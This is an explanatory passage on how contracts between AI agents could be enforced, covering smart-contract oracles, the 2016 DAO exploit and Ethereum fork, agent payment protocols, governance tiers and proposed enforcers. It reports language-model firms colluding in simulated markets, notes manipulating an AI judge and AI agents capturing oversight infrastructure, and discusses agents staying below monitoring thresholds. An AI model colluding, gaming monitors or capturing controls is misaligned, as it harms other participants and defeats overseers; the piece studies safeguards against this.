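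But the program has no information about the loading dock. Many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, and Chan and colleagues consider smart contracts inapplicable without a reliable digital connection to those facts. A source of outside data is usually called an oracle. If the oracle here is the van's tracker, a false arrival time is worth $300 to the courier, and every computer on the ledger will process the wrong payment as programmed.

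*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes an "AI judge" as the oracle for work that a simple program can't assess, such as a written report. The judge would compare the report with the contract's requirements and return a pass or a fail, and the smart contract would act on that verdict. A party could then try to manipulate the judge instead of improving its work. To guard against this, the paper proposes that independent bodies supply the judges and test them strictly. That seems sensible, but both sides would again have to trust an institution.

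Smart contracts also leave power with the people who write the code and those who can change the ledger. Both kinds of power mattered in the best-known smart contract failure.

### The DAO theft and the Ethereum fork

The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a public ledger with its own currency, ether. In spring 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. An investor who disagreed with the others could leave and take a share of the money into a separate fund.

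On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the code that let investors leave the fund. The code paid investors before reducing their recorded balances. The attacker's program submitted another request to leave after each payment, while the balance was still unchanged. With 20 requests, someone entitled to move 10 ether could move 200. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether into a separate fund this way.

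The computers that maintained the ledger had all run the program exactly as written, and nobody had forged a signature or a record. The investors could have read the code before they paid, but reading it would have protected only those able to spot the mistake. Some people argued that the code was the agreement, so the investors had accepted everything the attacker did.

Under the DAO's rules, the attacker had to wait about four weeks before withdrawing the ether. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the ledger's software with a one-off exception, which moved the DAO's ether to a contract that let investors reclaim it. The developers couldn't impose this version. Each operator of a computer that added entries to the ledger had to choose whether to run it, and most did on 20 July 2016. Such a change is called a hard fork, because the ledger splits in two if some operators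 keep the old rules. A minority kept them, and their ledger, on which the theft was never reversed, became known as Ethereum Classic.

So the theft could be reversed, but only through the combined choices of developers, operators, currency exchanges and users, many of whom had no part in the original contract. An informal vote weighted by ether holdings favoured the fork, though holders of only a small share of all ether voted.

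The size of the loss surely helped, because The DAO had held roughly a seventh of all ether and its failure threatened the whole ledger. Nobody would split a ledger over the courier's $300, so the parties to an ordinary dispute have no appeal unless they write one into the program beforehand, for example by letting a named arbitrator redirect the money. That arbitrator would then have some of the power the escrow company had before the smart contract replaced it.

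### Who controls agent payments

Agents can also pay through more conventional channels. In 2025, companies published several protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) for these payments.

- Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses digitally signed "mandates" as evidence of what a user authorised an agent to buy.
- OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It lets an agent such as ChatGPT pass an order and a payment credential to a merchant.
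- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in May 2025. A web server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment, typically in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

All three are open standards, so other companies can build on them. But an open specification doesn't give its users control over the services that move the money. If an agent pays by card, the bank and the payment processor can decline the payment, and the bank can often reverse it later. With x402, a service called a facilitator can check the payment and submit it to a ledger, and the issuer of the digital currency may be able to freeze the funds. A company could hand its protocol to an independent foundation and still run the service that most agents use with it.

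These protocols mainly cover authorisation and payment. A signed mandate could prove that the shop allowed its agent to spend $1,000, but it wouldn't show when the van arrived. The parties would still need a record of the delivery and somebody to judge it.

Agents also need common ways to find and message one another, and the choice of protocol for this can be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues point out that a protocol becomes more useful as more parties adopt it, which favours companies with large existing networks. Google, for example, introduced its Agent2Agent communication protocol together with large enterprises.

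Internet routing shows how long a weakness can last once everyone depends on a protocol. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange information about where to send traffic, but the protocol doesn't verify that information. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because switching early brings little benefit until enough others follow. Agent protocols could run into the same problem.

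### How one company's reach shrinks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, sorts deployments into three tiers based on the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. The last column below applies the tiers to the courier contract.

| Tier | Who governs | Basis of trust | What the shop could do about a late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
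| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | Inspect both agents' logs, reverse the payment and change either agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | An agreement or a mediating party | Stop its own agent and complain under the shared rules |
| Open environments | No central authority, though participants may adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or no trust at all | Refuse further business and rely on safeguards arranged beforehand |

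In the first tier, the shop and the courier would be departments of the same company, which could enforce the contract itself. In the second, whoever runs the shared framework, such as a marketplace, usually enforces it. The shop can still control what its own agent does, but it needs the marketplace's help to see the courier's records or recover its money. In the third, there may be no enforcer unless the parties bring one, such as an escrow service.

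A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, regardless of what they can do. Even if it runs fifty agents under its own rules, it faces the problems of an open environment as soon as one of them deals with a stranger's agent.

Delegation further limits what a company can check. Suppose the courier's agent creates another agent to arrange part of the journey. Reid and colleagues recommend that the new agent generally receive only some of the first one's permissions. A manager can check this within a single company, but the shop has no access to the courier's systems, so it might not learn about the second agent until something went wrong. Working out who caused a delay would then require records from every company in the chain.

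Most companies have not yet had to enforce contracts between agents. Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that companies mainly used agents for internal work or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks, and rarely set out to make agents coordinate. There is therefore little evidence about enforcement between companies. But Reid and colleagues also report that consumers' own agents have started using companies' services, so a company that deploys a single customer-service agent may already be dealing with agents it doesn't govern.

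### Three proposals for an enforcer

Chan and colleagues list tools that different organisations could run. Private companies already provide escrow, banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and a trusted intermediary could hold identity information. They suggest that specialised institutions like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many internet standards, could maintain the tools. Governments might have to require some tools, such as reversals that merchants would rather not offer. When several organisations run the tools, one can sometimes correct another, as when a bank reverses a payment that an escrow service released by mistake. But a shop might have to pursue the same complaint with each of them.

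*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a more centralised market. An agent could enter only after a central directory had linked its cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner. If the agent breached trust, the market could revoke its credentials and freeze its deposit. Several independent bodies of trained human overseers would supervise the automated system, with authority to investigate and intervene. The courier could appeal to these overseers, provided they could review decisions fast enough, which the paper describes as doubtful.

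*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding the enforcer to published rules. A public manifest sets out what agents are forbidden to do and the penalties for doing it. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' logged actions and messages with the manifest, and another called the Controller imposes the penalties. In one version, an agent moves from "active" to "warning", "fined" and "suspended" as violations add up, and it can regain its standing through good conduct.

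As with the transfer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty must exceed the most an agent could gain by breaking a rule. This assumes the Oracle catches every violation. If it caught only half and never accused an innocent agent, the penalty would have to exceed twice that gain.

The companion experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which two language models acted as firms and chose how much of each product to make. The firms can collude by dividing up the products so that each faces less competition. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions.

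- Without any rules against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion.
- Written instructions not to collude brought no reliable improvement.
- With the Oracle and Controller, severe collusion fell to 5.6%, or five runs.

This is good evidence that enforced penalties can work where instructions fail, at least for the six pairings of models in the test. It is weaker evidence about contracts between real companies, because the researchers ran both the market and the enforcer. The Oracle also used public market outcomes, so neither firm could hide its output or supply a false record.

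| Proposal | Who would operate the enforcer | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Different companies, banks and public bodies for different functions | Whoever can reverse the transaction, sometimes under a legal duty |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | A market with a central directory, automated overseers and independently supplied AI judges | Several independent bodies of human overseers |
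| Pierucci and colleagues | Whoever runs the Oracle and the Controller | Presumably whoever can replace the manifest or switch off the programs |

Pierucci and colleagues describe what the enforcement programs do but don't specify who operates them. Human regulators could inspect the rules and each agent's status and past penalties. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the Controller could impose only penalties listed in the manifest, and it recorded each one in a log that allows additions but no deletions. These limits make it hard for an operator to invent a penalty unnoticed. They don't stop the Oracle from misreading the evidence, and a wrongly suspended agent still loses the work it missed, even after it returns to "active".

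*Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that the market it proposes needs some central infrastructure, and that powerful people or a group of AI agents might capture it. They could then disable the safeguards or turn them against other participants. For example, someone who controlled the directory could shut out a competitor by revoking its agents' credentials.

The two frameworks also differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues publish the rules so that agents and auditors can check them. *Distributional AGI Safety* would hide the exact thresholds that trigger an intervention, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. But an agent suspended under a hidden threshold can't tell whether the enforcer followed its own rules. One compromise would be to publish the offences and penalties, keep the thresholds from the agents, and let an independent auditor check the enforcer's decisions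 against those thresholds. The auditor would also need the original evidence, since an operator could apply the right threshold to a false record.
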